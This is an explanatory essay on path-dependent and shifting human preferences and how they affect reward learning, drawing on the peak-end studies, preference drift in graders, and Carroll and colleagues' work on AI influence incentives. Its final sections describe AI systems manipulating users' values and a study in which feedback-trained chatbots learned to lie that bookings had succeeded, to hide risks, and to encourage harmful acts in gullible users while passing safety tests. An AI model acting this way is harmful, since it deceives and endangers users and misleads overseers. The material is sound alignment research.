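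Sometimes the summary is a single number. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) mentions recent work on "stock-augmented" decisions, which can express goals such as keeping a total within a given range. A system that knows its total so far can tell whether the next step should raise or lower it.

### Adding a better end to a painful experience

One of the best-known path-dependent judgements also requires only a small memory, but optimising it has an unpleasant result. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to put one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 seconds more while the water warmed to about 15°C. Most of them found these extra 30 seconds less painful but still unpleasant.

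The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32, or 69 per cent, chose the longer one. In a replication without continuous discomfort ratings, 24 of 37 did. The improvement at the end seems to have mattered. Among the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points on a 14-point scale, 17 chose the longer trial, compared with five of the other 11.

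Kahneman and colleagues explain this with the peak-end pattern. When people look back on an unpleasant episode, the average of how bad it felt at its worst and at its end predicts their judgement fairly well, and its length adds little to the prediction. In a study of colonoscopies lasting from 4 to 69 minutes, duration had no significant effect on how bad patients later said the procedure had been. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) contrast such judgements with the rule that adding moments of misery should make an experience worse, a rule they say has the force of a logical principle.

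Suppose one treatment consists of a minute of pain at level 8, and another adds a second minute at level 5. The peak-end rule averages the peak and final levels of pain, so it scores the first treatment 8 and the second 6.5. The second seems less bad, even though its total pain is 13 instead of 8.

A system can apply this rule by remembering only the highest pain so far and the latest pain. On a scale from 0 to 10, these have 66 possible combinations, however long the treatment lasts. The reward for each minute can be the change in the judgement, as in Bowling and colleagues' construction. The reward is then −8 for the first minute and +1.5 for the second, so an AI that maximises it adds the second minute of pain.

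The AI might prolong the treatment further. If each minute it can either lower the pain by one level or end the treatment, it gets the best judgement from the patient by going through 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 1. The judgement improves from 8 to 4.5, while total pain rises from 8 to 36. Enlarging the state makes the problem easy to solve, but doesn't establish whether the judgement was worth optimising.

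The experiment also suggests how path dependence can turn into dynamic inconsistency. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that the students who chose the longer trial would have kept their hand in the water if someone had offered them a dry towel after 60 seconds. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. In the numerical example, a patient who judges the whole episode after the first minute prefers to continue, because 6.5 is better than 8. If they ignore the first minute, continuing means pain of 5 and stopping means none, so they stop. The same person could choose the longer treatment in advance and abandon it halfway.

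Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake, and they have good evidence. On average, the students said the longer trial caused less discomfort overall, which cannot be right if it contained everything in the shorter one and more. None of them mentioned any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. But the diner who wants variety has no false beliefs about what they ate, so the experiment doesn't show that preferences about order are mistakes in general.

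### Risks that have passed

The judges so far have scored one trajectory at a time. Some people also care about what might have happened but didn't. Bowling and colleagues give the example of an agent that randomly receives 0 or 1 and then chooses between another 0 and another 1. The agent wants a high average total but dislikes variance. Suppose it values a plan at the mean total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a value of 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first number is better, because the total is then always 1, with no variance, for a value of 1.

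The plan requires the agent to turn down a free 1 if it has already received a 1. By then the total is no longer uncertain, and an agent that looks only ahead will prefer 2 to 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and suggest adding information to the state. If the state records the first reward, a stationary policy can carry out the plan, but these preferences also violate independence. The agent prefers a certain 2 to a certain 1, but if each is mixed with an even chance of 1, the values become 0.75 and 1 and the order reverses. No score for individual trajectories can represent these preferences, and memory alone won't stop the agent from changing its mind.

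In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, the economist Mark Machina (1989) addresses whether such an agent *should* change its mind. He imagines a parent with one treat and two children. The parent doesn't mind which child gets it, but thinks tossing a coin is fairer than just giving it to either. The daughter wins the toss. The son points out that the parent prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat outright, and asks for another toss.

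If the parent looks only ahead, the son is right. The options are the same as before, so the parent should toss again after every toss, and nobody ever gets the treat. Most parents would reply that he has had his chance. Machina argues that this reply is sensible because the parent cares about how the treat was allocated as well as who gets it, and the first toss is part of how it was allocated. Ignoring the past would mean treating what can still happen as separate from what could have happened, which is inconsistent with the parent's preferences. On this view, a risk that someone has run still counts, even if the outcome they risked did not happen.

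The same argument applies to a famous puzzle about money, which *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) describes using a lottery with 100 tickets. In the first problem, people choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $1 million on tickets 1–89, $5 million on tickets 90–99 and nothing on ticket 100. In the second, tickets 1–89 pay nothing either way, and people choose between $1 million on tickets 90–100 and $5 million on tickets 90–99. Many people choose the certain $1 million in the first problem and the chance of $5 million in the second.

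Suppose they choose only after learning that the winning ticket is one of the last 11. Both problems then offer $1 million for certain or a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Someone who considers only future outcomes must choose the same way in both, so they break one of their plans. Machina would let them choose differently, because in one case they have just missed an 89 per cent chance of a million dollars and in the other they have missed nothing.

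Peter Hammond, whose "potential addict" appeared earlier, draws the opposite conclusion. He holds that rational people consider only what lies ahead and also carry out their plans. Under some technical assumptions, only people who maximise expected utility can do both in every decision problem, so he rejects preferences that violate expected utility rather than the requirement to look only ahead.

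*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* replies to Hammond's argument with a dilemma about what the person ultimately wants. If they value prospects for their own sake, they face a new prospect once the first draw is over, and it is not irrational to change course to get the one they now prefer. If they value prospects only as a means to outcomes, nothing they ultimately care about prevents them from keeping to the original plan. Either way, the argument does not show that their preferences are irrational. This defence does not rely on Machina's claim that past risks still matter.

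In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson accept a version of that claim for fairness. They argue that a fair chance benefits a child even if the child loses, and that the parent would destroy this benefit by going back on the result. For instance, if the parent tosses again only when the daughter wins, her overall chance falls to a quarter and her brother's rises to three quarters. This answer doesn't cover a parent who would toss again whoever won, since the chances then stay equal. For that case, Bradley and Stefánsson mention another answer, that the daughter has a right to the treat once she has won it.

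They don't extend this defence to every risk. If someone prefers bets with known odds and then receives information that makes the odds unclear, the earlier clarity leaves no lasting benefit to protect, so that person has little reason to stick to the plan. Whether the past left such a benefit seems the right test. The coin toss gave the children something that a later choice can preserve or take away. It is harder to see what lasting benefit a missed chance of a million dollars leaves someone who cares only about money.

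When past events do affect what is right now, a system can include them in the state. An assistant helping the parent would need to record only that the toss took place and who won. If the state includes the fact that the daughter won a fair toss, the assistant can reach the right answer by looking ahead from there.

### Learning path-dependent judgements from comparisons

Most recent methods for learning from comparisons make the usual assumption that each step has a reward. Examples are *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), which adds people's stated reasons to their choices, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026).

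In the cold-water choices, the longer trial equals the shorter one plus 30 seconds, so a Bradley–Terry model can fit the 69 per cent preference for the longer one only by giving those 30 seconds a positive reward, of about 0.79. If the state is just the water temperature and a dry hand earns 0, the system will rank having a hand in water at 14 to 15°C above keeping it dry, and might put a dry hand in. A system that used the peak-end rule would still prolong a painful trial, but it would leave a dry hand alone, because the cold water would raise both the peak and the final pain for someone who had none.

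Some recent work does use a summary of the past. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies systems that cannot observe the state directly. It fits rewards to belief states, which are the probabilities a system assigns to possible states given its observations. A belief state summarizes what past observations imply about the present state, but not necessarily what the person has been through, so two patients in the same condition could have the same belief state after very different treatments.

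Alinejad and colleagues learn rewards that do depend on history, but from comparisons made by a program. The program is an automaton that tracks stages like a reward machine but has no rewards attached. In one version, it ranks two trajectories mainly by how many subgoals each completed in the right order, and then by how close each came to the next subgoal. The system fits a reward model to these rankings and trains a policy on it, either once or in repeated rounds.

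In grid worlds and continuous environments, this method learned tasks in which the order of events matters and outperformed reward machines with hand-set rewards. Alinejad and colleagues also prove that the resulting policy is close to optimal if the comparisons are consistent, the reward model is flexible enough and the system explores sufficiently. But the automaton supplies the memory as well as the rankings, so the system starts with information about which parts of the past matter. If human judges supplied the rankings, this would be a large part of what the system had to learn.

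*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of alignment methods, describes a more general model in which a utility function scores whole sequences of states and actions. This model can represent the diner, the patient and many other judges. But the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, so a learner needs some idea of which summary of a sequence to look for.

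Well-chosen comparisons could narrow the search. For example, an experimenter could ask whether someone prefers pain of 8 followed by pain of 5 to pain of 8 alone, and whether they prefer pain of 5 to no pain. Any model with a fixed reward for each level of pain must predict the same answer to both questions, while the peak-end rule predicts yes to the first and no to the second.

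## Standards that change over time

A diner who wants variety can keep the same standard for life, because only the record of past meals changes. Other people revise the standard itself, which violates the second assumption behind the stationary-policy theorem, that the same reward function applies at every date.

### Who should get the kidney?

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Each description gave eight facts, including how many years of life the patient would gain, how long they had waited, how many children depended on them and whether they had committed violent crimes. There were five sessions of 60 comparisons each, about two days apart on average. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts in a new order so that people would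 not recognise them. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

When people faced the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their more common answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were evenly split or when they took longer to answer.

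The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. They checked how often two models of the same person predicted the same choice of patient in 10,000 new comparisons. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

To see what kind of change this was, they divided people at the median on both measures. The 147 people with steady answers and steady models relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on, as did another 49 whose answers were steady but whose models changed, which looks like simplification. Another 55 people changed their answers but changed their models little, which looks more like noise around a fixed rule.

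The remaining 153 were unstable on both measures. They used many facts and kept changing how much weight they gave each one. Keswani and colleagues suggest that some of this was random, but it is hard to say how much, because their measure of reweighting adds up all the changes so far. It can only rise from session to session, and random answers would make it rise too.

Instability made people's answers harder to predict. A neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. For a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points. Some of this error is unavoidable, because if someone gives their less common answer 15 per cent of the time, a model that always predicts the more common one will be wrong that often. But for the least stable group, errors also tended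 to increase as people made more comparisons after the models were trained, so the models were going out of date.

These were hypothetical choices by laypeople, and even those who completed all five sessions took only about eight days. Preferences can change much more over a lifetime. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that adolescents give more weight to novelty and their peers' approval, while older adults care more about emotionally meaningful relationships. People also often come to value an option more highly after choosing it, especially if their original preference was weak.

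### Graders who revise their criteria

People who grade AI outputs also change their standards as they work. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine software practitioners grade a language model's attempts to pick out the names mentioned in tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but often discovered them only by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift".

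Some practitioners added a criterion when they met a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two of them at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept answers in which most of the items were proper nouns. One practitioner twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades. A system trained on those grades would learn a standard that the grader had already given up.

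Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because the practitioners were adapting them to the outputs they saw. A new model would produce different outputs and might prompt further changes. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar drift among experts and lay users, and raises the question of how much of it is genuine revision and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs shown.

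*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies. In one, students saw 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and judged whether each was blue. When blue dots became rarer after the first 200, the students began to call dots blue that they had previously called not blue. The effect persisted when the researchers warned people about the change, told them to be consistent and paid them to be consistent. In another study, people reviewed research proposals as if they sat on an ethics board. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

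Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In many search tasks, people miss more targets when targets are rare, a contrast that Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) investigated. Feedback seems to determine which effect occurs. *How one block of trials influences the next* describes a large online study where volunteers judged images of skin lesions. When told after each image whether they were right, they became more reluctant to report disease when it was rare. Without feedback, they became slightly more willing to report it, but the change was not statistically significant.

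Graders of AI outputs often judge qualities such as tone or helpfulness, for which nobody can give them the correct answer. If a model improves and bad outputs become rare, graders may therefore start to reject outputs they would once have passed. Some judgements are more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people who rated how similar two AI responses were gave very consistent ratings when they saw the same pair again after a long delay.

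### A decision process with several standards

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to people whose standards change. Their dynamic-reward decision process, or DR-MDP, consists of:

- a set of states and a set of actions, as before
- a set of standards that the person might hold, each labelled θ
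- a reward function R_θ for each standard
- the probabilities of the next state *and the next standard*, given the current state, standard and action.

Here θ covers anything about the person that affects their evaluations, including moods, beliefs and preferences. Any standard can score any step, even one that takes place while the person holds a different standard. This matters because people have views about what should happen to them after they change their minds.

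A policy is optimal under a standard if it has the highest expected total score when that standard scores every step. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal under all the standards the person might come to hold. An ordinary decision process has only one standard, so it cannot be ambiguous.

Suppose an assistant orders a person one meal a day for three days. On day 1, the person scores a salad +1 and a burger −1. On days 2 and 3, they score a salad −1 and a burger +1. Each day's scores apply to the meals on all three days. The scores change whatever the assistant orders, so the example does not cover the harder case in which the AI causes the change.

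| Plan | Total by the day-1 standard | Total by the later standard | Total if each day's standard scores that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always salad | 3 | −3 | −1 |
| Always burger | −3 | 3 | 1 |
| Follow the current wish | −1 | 1 | 3 |

The problem is normatively ambiguous because always ordering salad is best by the day-1 standard, while always ordering burgers is best by the later standard. Following the current wish each day means ordering one salad and then two burgers, which isn't best by either standard.

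A weighted average of the two standards doesn't produce a compromise. Salad every day is best if the day-1 standard gets more than half the weight, and burgers every day are best if it gets less. With equal weights, salads and burgers both score 0, so all eight possible plans tie.

### Why a larger state is not enough

If the state includes the person's current standard, following their current wish becomes a stationary policy of ordering a salad in the state "prefers salad" and a burger in the state "prefers burgers". Expanding the state also worked for path-dependent judgements, where the diner who wanted variety needed only a record of the last dish, but that remedy relied on several premises, not all of which hold here.

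| Premise or conclusion | Diner who wants variety | Person whose standard changes |
|---|---|---|
| One score ranks every complete sequence of meals. | True. Two different dishes score 1 and a repeated dish scores 0. | False. Three salads come first by one standard and last by the other. |
| The state can record everything that affects the score. | True. It records the last dish. | True. It records the current standard. |
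| Every action in the enlarged state has a definite reward. | True. Changing dishes earns 1 and repeating one earns 0. | False. A burger on day 2 earns −1 by the day-1 standard and +1 by the later one. |
| Some stationary policy is therefore optimal. | True. Order the other dish. | True only after somebody chooses the rewards, and different choices give different policies. |

A record of the person's current standard shows what they want now, but not whether the assistant should score today's burger by that standard or by the one they held on day 1.

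If each day's meal is scored by that day's standard, which may seem the obvious rule, following the current wish earns 3 and is optimal. But on day 1 the person also disliked the idea of eating burgers on days 2 and 3, and this rule gives that view no weight. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone who puts θ in the state has either tacitly adopted this rule or left open which standard should score each step.

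Sometimes the person adopts the rule themselves. Suppose that on day 1 they had said, "Order whatever I feel like at the time", and still agreed with this on days 2 and 3. Their tastes would change, but they would judge every meal by a single standard, whether it matches that day's taste. All their selves would agree on the rewards, and enlarging the state would solve the problem. Enlarging the state fails only when the selves disagree about how a change of taste should count.

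Carroll and colleagues also prove that the stationary-policy result holds again if the state contains the whole history and somebody has chosen a single score for complete histories, which include the standards held along the way. The proof works for any score, so it can't help anyone decide which one to use.

### Is the drift just noise?

A sceptic could reply that people have fixed standards but apply them unreliably. On this view, engineers should ask each question several times and average the answers to reduce the errors.

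Much of the kidney evidence fits this explanation. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone whose scores for two patients differ by 2 will choose the lower-scoring patient 12 per cent of the time without changing their mind. An earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), found instability of about this size. Its larger experiment analysed 52 people over as many as ten sessions. On three contested comparisons, people departed from their usual answer 12 to 14 per cent of the time, but on three easy ones, at most 1 per cent of the time. They were also less stable when their other answers implied that the two patients were nearly tied. If each answer has an independent 12 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority of nine answers will be wrong only 0.2 per cent of the time, so averaging would work very well.

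Boerstler and colleagues also checked whether the apparent changes could come from fitting models to small samples. On average, models fitted to the same person's answers in different sessions agreed on 80 per cent of all possible comparisons. When the researchers replaced the person's answers with those of a fixed rule, agreement rose to 89 per cent. Small samples therefore explain only part of the disagreement. But the fixed rule never made a mistake, and a person with a fixed standard would make some, so this test doesn't rule out noise in people's answers as the cause of the rest.

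The timing and direction of changes provide better evidence. Random errors should be equally common after a short gap and a long one, but Keswani and colleagues found that agreement fell with time. The growing prediction errors are less conclusive, because participants who became more careless each session would produce the same pattern.

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether uses of antithesis in research papers were annoying, and unknowingly labelled 80 examples twice. One annotator kept 61 of the 80 labels. Three of their changes were to "annoying" and four were from it, which looks like noise. The other annotator changed fewer labels, keeping 67, but the share of recent examples they found annoying rose from 5.6 to 10.0 per cent between two batches labelled on different days, and was flat within each batch. That looks more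 like a shift in standards.

Standards can also change in a pattern without becoming stricter or more lenient. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story, then repeated the task months later. The expert divided the texts in nearly the same places but gave the segments different labels. The two sequences of labels were much the same, but offset by one step. Because the study covers only one expert, it shows that such patterns are possible but not how common they are.

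If a standard really has changed, averaging gives a misleading answer. In the meal example, the average score over the three days is −1/3 for salad and +1/3 for a burger, so an assistant that used the average would order burgers every day. If engineers had asked only on days 1 and 2, both averages would be zero. The result depends on how often they asked while the person held each standard, which is a poor reason to favour either standard.

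### Telling a change of mind from a mistake

An assistant should usually ignore a mistake but may need to respect a change of mind, and either can lead to the same behaviour. The people in the kidney study who came to rely on fewer facts may have been tired, which would make their earlier answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favour their later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which happened from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons. They also suggest showing people their inconsistent answers.

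Asking people to confirm each choice catches only some mistakes. Boerstler and colleagues did this in their larger experiment, and people went back less than 2 per cent of the time, even on contested comparisons, so most of the reversals were probably not accidental selections. But people who are tired can make a hasty judgement and just as easily confirm it.

Some changes reflect learning. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people each labelled the persuasion techniques in 30 dialogues, practised on about 175 other dialogues for two weeks, and then labelled the original 30 again. On average, they kept about 65 per cent of their original labels. Several of the most common changes replaced a vague label with a more specific one. A language model also predicted the practice labels slightly better when given examples with the later labels rather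 than the earlier ones, scoring 0.536 instead of 0.521 on a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1.

This is modest evidence that the later labels were better. After the first round, the annotators attended a session to clear up misunderstandings, so the practice labels and the later labels may simply share conventions that the first labels lacked. Averaging the two rounds would still be a mistake if the annotators learned something between rounds.

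Whether a standard should shift also depends on what the judgement is for. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones are scarce, but a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. Similarly, a grader picking the best of four answers should compare them with each other, but a grader checking answers for dangerous medical advice should apply the same threshold however rare such advice becomes.

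Other apparent changes of standard come from changes in a person's condition or beliefs. Carroll and colleagues mention someone who doesn't want breakfast because they have just eaten it. They would have agreed beforehand that they wouldn't want a second one, so the assistant can record the first breakfast in the state. If someone stops ordering salads because they wrongly believe the lettuce is contaminated, the assistant should correct the belief instead of treating it as a new taste. But in practice, methods that learn rewards from people's feedback tend to mix beliefs and moods with preferences, and separating them is difficult.

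It is impossible to tell from the scores alone which kind of change has occurred. In one version of the meal example, the person is a dieter who gives in to temptation after the first day. In another, they are recovering from an eating disorder and have stopped being afraid of burgers. The rewards and the timing are identical, but most people would favor the day-1 standard in the first version and the later standard in the second. Carroll and colleagues make the same argument with a different pair of stories, and conclude that the right policy may depend on facts that the mathematical description leaves out.

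People can legitimately change their minds without their earlier standard having been wrong. Someone may want to save for a house at 25 and to travel at 30, and be rested, well informed and able to give good reasons both times. More careful measurement would confirm that they held both standards, but it wouldn't show which one should guide their spending.

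## When the AI can change the standards it is judged by

In the meal example, the person's taste changed regardless of what the assistant ordered. But an assistant can also affect how people will later judge it. A music recommender changes what its users enjoy, and a tutor changes what a student finds interesting. A system rewarded for good evaluations can therefore earn more reward either by better meeting a person's current standard or by shifting them to one that is easier to meet.

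### Influence compared with doing nothing

People's standards also change without any help from AI, so we can only say that a system changed someone by comparing them with how they would have been otherwise. Carroll and colleagues make the comparison with a system that always does nothing:

- The natural evolution of a person's standards consists of the sequences of standards they might go through if the system did nothing, with the probability of each.
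- A policy influences the person if it changes any of these probabilities.
- An objective creates an influence incentive if *every* policy that is optimal for it influences the person.

If even one optimal policy lets people's preferences evolve as they naturally would, the system has no incentive to influence them, because it can get the best possible score without doing so. The definition covers side effects as well as manipulation. It also includes changes for the better, so a therapy chatbot that helps a patient recover counts as influencing them.

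The comparison requires a clear definition of doing nothing, and sometimes there isn't one. A news feed, for example, has to show something. In their news example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary articles as doing nothing, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Converting Bob

Their main example concerns Bob, whom an AI can either leave alone or show conspiracy theories. Showing him the theories makes him a believer from the next step on, and leaving him alone for a step turns him back. He scores the AI's actions as follows:

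| | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original standard | 10 | −100 |
| Bob's standard once converted | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob scores each step by the standard he holds at that step, and the AI maximises the total. Leaving him alone for H steps gives a total of 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories every time scores −100 on the first step and 100 on each later one, for a total of 100(H − 2). Leaving him alone gives the higher total over two steps, by 20 to 0, but converting him gives the higher total over three, by 100 to 30, and the gap widens with every further step.

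One might object that −100 is too small a penalty. If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his objection should grow with the time he would spend as one. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and each version of Bob would keep giving more extreme scores to outweigh the other's.

Maximising momentary scores can even lead an AI to act against a judgement that the person holds both before and after being influenced. In another of their examples, a person originally scores being left alone 5 and being influenced 0. Once influenced, they score these 25 and 20. By both standards, it is better to leave the person alone at every step, so it is clear what the AI should do. But the influenced person gives both options higher scores. Over three steps, leaving them alone gives a total of 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping gives 0 +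 20 + 25 = 45.

### Why long horizons favour influence

Carroll and colleagues prove a general theorem that covers Bob's case. It applies to finite problems in which the outcome of every action is certain and the person can hold either of two standards. The person begins with the original standard. At some point the system can reach, a particular action switches them to the new standard, and nothing can switch them back. Suppose that after the switch, some policy achieves a higher long-run average of momentary scores per step than any policy could achieve without the switch. Then for every sufficiently long horizon, maximising the total of momentary scores creates an influence incentive.

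The proof compares a fixed loss with a gain that keeps growing. With Bob's numbers, the AI loses 110 on the first step by converting him (−100 instead of 10) and gains 90 on each later step (100 instead of 10), so two later steps more than make up for the loss. Bob can be turned back, so he doesn't strictly meet the theorem's conditions, but the arithmetic is the same. A stronger objection at the start only delays the point at which the total gain exceeds the loss. If Bob scored the first step at minus one million, reaching that point would take about 11,000 steps.

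Exponential discounting changes this because it makes the total of the later gains finite. Over an infinite horizon, the AI converts Bob only if γ is above 0.55, and for any fixed γ, a strong enough objection would protect him permanently.

Shortening the horizon is therefore only a partial safeguard. It rules out influence that takes many steps, and it can remove the incentive for other influence. But some influence takes only one step and is rewarded immediately, while its harms come later. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a trusting reader scores ordinary news 2 and clickbait 3, but a single clickbait article leaves them permanently disillusioned, and they then score news 1 and clickbait 0. A system that considers only the next article shows clickbait. Over two articles, news followed by clickbait scores 5 in total, and clickbait followed by news scores 4, so a system that looks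 further ahead saves the clickbait until the end.

If this system replans before each article and looks two articles ahead, it always plans to show clickbait next time and never does. It procrastinates like the naive planners discussed earlier, though here the result is harmless.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to discourage clickbait. Carroll and colleagues warn that a longer horizon could also let a system learn slower ways to influence users, such as making them addicted, so a change that removes one kind of influence may introduce another.

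It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. For example, a recommender might always pick the video with the highest predicted viewing time for the rest of the session. It makes one choice at a time, but its predictions come from sessions run by an earlier version. If engineers keep retraining it on new sessions, they are in effect doing policy iteration, so with accurate enough predictions the recommender would end up with the same policy as one that planned the whole session.

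### Eight objectives

Designers can also change whose scores the AI maximises, instead of adjusting the horizon. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including the total of momentary scores. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning come close to maximising this total, because they treat each click or minute of viewing as a reward from the user as they are at the time.

The **final standard** objective scores every step by the standard the person holds at the end, on the theory that people judge best in hindsight. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles it, since annotators usually read a whole response before judging it. Bob's original objection no longer counts, so even over a single step, converting him scores 100 by the converted Bob's standard, while leaving him alone scores 10. Carroll and colleagues suggest that chatbots may flatter and deceive for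 a similar reason, if training rewards whatever the annotator ends up approving of.

**The initial standard.** Engineers could instead fit a reward model to a person once and then train the system on long simulated conversations with them. The person's later standards would no longer affect the score, but the AI might still change them. If Bob begins with his original standard, the AI leaves him alone. If he begins as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one, and it would convert him again if he recovered. Refitting the reward model from time to time may not help, because a person whom the system has kept in one state will keep endorsing that state.

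This objective also doesn't always preserve the standard it uses. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man, also called Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He doesn't pursue it, but an AI could motivate him to, and once he became a poet he would hate it. By his initial standard, the best policy is to make him a poet and keep him one, even though he would then score his life at −10 on every step. The AI gains nothing from the change in his standard itself, which is a by-product of giving him what he originally wanted.

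The **natural-shift standard** scores each step by the standard the person would have held at that time without the AI. Some earlier research on recommender systems used a similar idea. It allows for people growing up or changing their minds on their own, but the AI gets no credit for helping them improve further. It also fails in Derek's case. He would have kept his ambition if the AI had done nothing, so the AI pushes him into poetry.

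**A privileged standard.** Designers could decide that one standard is right and use it throughout. For example, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed following what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. This works if the designers choose well and can work out what the standard implies, but the objective doesn't help them do either. If they choose Derek's ambition, the result is the same as with his initial standard.

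Under the **myopic objective**, the AI considers only the current step and the person's current standard, like a simple recommender that shows whatever the user is most likely to click. Chatbot training also fits if a whole response counts as one step. The AI leaves the original Bob alone, but it shows clickbait and pushes Derek into poetry.

Carroll and colleagues propose maximising momentary scores using only policies under which the person's standards evolve exactly as they naturally would. By definition, this rules out any influence on those standards, including the kind people want from a tutor or a therapist.

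**Improvement by every standard.** Their other proposal lets the AI influence a person only through policies that are at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person might come to hold. Among these, the AI picks one that it can't improve by one standard without making it worse by another. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both think that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career. The weakness is that an action is ruled out if it is worse than inaction by even one standard. If only inaction qualifies, Carroll and colleagues think designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

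The table compares the results for Bob, Derek, and the trusting reader. The results for Bob apply if he begins unconverted and the horizon is at least three steps.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary scores | Converts him | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait at the end |
| Final standard | Converts him | Makes him a poet, then stops at the last step | News |
| Initial standard | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
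| Natural-shift standard | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
| Privileged standard | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
| Constrained | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Improvement by every standard | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

Derek's entry under the final standard is the strangest. When the AI stops encouraging him, he gives up poetry and recovers his old ambition, so at the end he approves of years that he hated at the time.

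Both the constrained objective and improvement by every standard avoid all the bad outcomes, but in these examples they do so by recommending inaction every time. Inaction is the right answer for Bob, but always recommending it would be a poor rule for an assistant whose users want to change.

These objectives correspond only loosely to real training methods. They assume, among other things, that the system can tell from its inputs what standard the person giving feedback holds. In practice, a reward model combines judgements from many people in many moods. Carroll and colleagues argue that such a mixture acts like an arbitrarily chosen privileged standard, and it is hard to see why it would strike the right balance.

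### Training chatbots on user feedback

These examples show what an optimal system would do, but a real system might never find such policies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training would find them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play its users and rate its responses with a thumbs up or down. They then trained Llama towards the approved responses and away from the others, and repeated the process.

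The chatbot began to behave harmfully within a few rounds. When simulated users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, it learned to give it. When its booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about errors, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Under the simulation's assumptions, users who tried it would enjoy it and then rate the chatbot more highly, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks.

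The model also learned to treat some users differently from others. In the therapy setting, the researchers made only 2 per cent of users willing to reward harmful advice, and gave those users backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in these users and responded appropriately to nearly everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

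Adding safety examples to the training did little to fix the problem, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking.

These results are good evidence that AI can learn in training to earn approval in ways the designers never intended, but weaker evidence that it can learn to change people's values. The drug users already wanted encouragement, and the booking lie changed a belief. Both can count as influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition, which includes beliefs and moods, but neither resembles turning Bob into a different person. The smoking case is closer to that, though Williams and colleagues describe its set-up as unrealistic. Their conversations also lasted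 only one or two turns. When they tried horizons of up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much, so the experiments don't test the theorem about long horizons.

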